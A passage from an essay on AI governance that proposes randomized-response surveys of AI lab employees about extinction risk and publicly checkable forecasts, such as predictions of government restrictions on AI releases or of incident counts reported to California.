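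Anonymous surveys could reach the many employees who will never resign or sign a letter. An outside organisation could ask everyone at a lab to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2036 and publish the response rate with the answers. It could also test Marks' impression that senior staff are more worried.

Employees may suspect that their employer could identify them, but survey researchers have a way to protect them. Suppose each of 1,000 employees secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they think the risk is above 10%. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 600 say yes, about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The other 100 come from the 500 who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff think the risk is above 10%. Nobody can tell whether any individual who said yes believes it. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill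 calls for such a survey, and it would test only whether insiders are sincere about the risk, not whether they are right.

### Making forecasts that someone can check

Competence is the hardest of the three to check. Insiders can't usefully bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. They could build a record by betting on nearer events, but Jeffrey warned that the odds someone accepts reveal their beliefs only within a certain range. A person of moderate means who thinks something is 80% likely should be willing to stake $1 on it at even odds, but might sensibly refuse to stake $1,000. Even a large bet may be too small to show much about a rich executive's beliefs. An employee who bets on whether his own company will have an accident could also profit by hiding one.

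Public forecasts with fixed terms avoid the second problem, even if no money is at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models. Terms this precise let people agree on whose forecast was right even if they disagree about almost everything else.

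No law in California requires AI companies to make forecasts like these. A lab could start by publishing its safety team's estimate of how many critical incidents it will report to the state next year, then let officials confirm the total.
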